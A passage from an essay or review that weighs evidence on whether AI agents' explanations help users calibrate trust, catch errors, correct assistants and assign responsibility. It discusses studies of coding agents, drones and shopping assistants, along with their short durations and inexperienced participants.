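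More checking doesn't necessarily lead to well-placed trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests, inspected the output and believed they had checked enough, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An explanation for such users would have to point out what the tests didn't cover.

Information about past performance may be more useful than reasons. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised four target-identifying drones, one of which was sometimes faulty. People who knew how accurate each drone was made better decisions than people who didn't. They also checked the three reliable drones more than necessary, as if those were faulty too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measured reliability figures calibrate trust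 better than an agent's own statements of confidence. The laptop user, for example, could see a note that 18 of the assistant's last 20 orders needed no correction.

### What these experiments leave out

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that most of these studies lasted an hour or less and used systems new to the participants. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for instance, had little experience delegating to agents and spent about 45 minutes in the study. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a year learns where it tends to go wrong and may read its explanations with that in mind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether their trust approaches the agent's reliability.

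Experienced users also have other ways to protect themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. An experiment that offers only an explanation and a choice to accept or reject may underestimate what these users can do with the same information.

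The objection that studies measure only stated trust applies mainly to Winikoff's experiment and to the trust questions in the study by He and colleagues. It does not apply to two other studies, whose results are mixed at best. Palod and colleagues paid people to judge answers correctly, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured whether people found errors.

The strongest reply is that explanations have purposes other than calibrating trust. They can also help users correct an assistant, as in the e-mail experiment by Kulesza and colleagues. A laptop user who learns that her assistant never received supplier B's quote can forward it, however much or little she trusts the assistant.

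Explanations can also support accountability. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. An auditor investigating a bad purchase needs the same kind of help, even if it comes too late to affect whether the user trusted the plan.

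The case that explanations help people learn is weaker, because Rodriguez's participants learned less about films and the dining game when they had explanations. But the people who taught PLOW or corrected CALO's procedures needed to know what the assistant had learned, not learn about the task itself. A fair test would have users work for several months with an assistant that had a wrong rule about approvals. It would compare how many purchases went wrong before users corrected the rule, with and without explanations.
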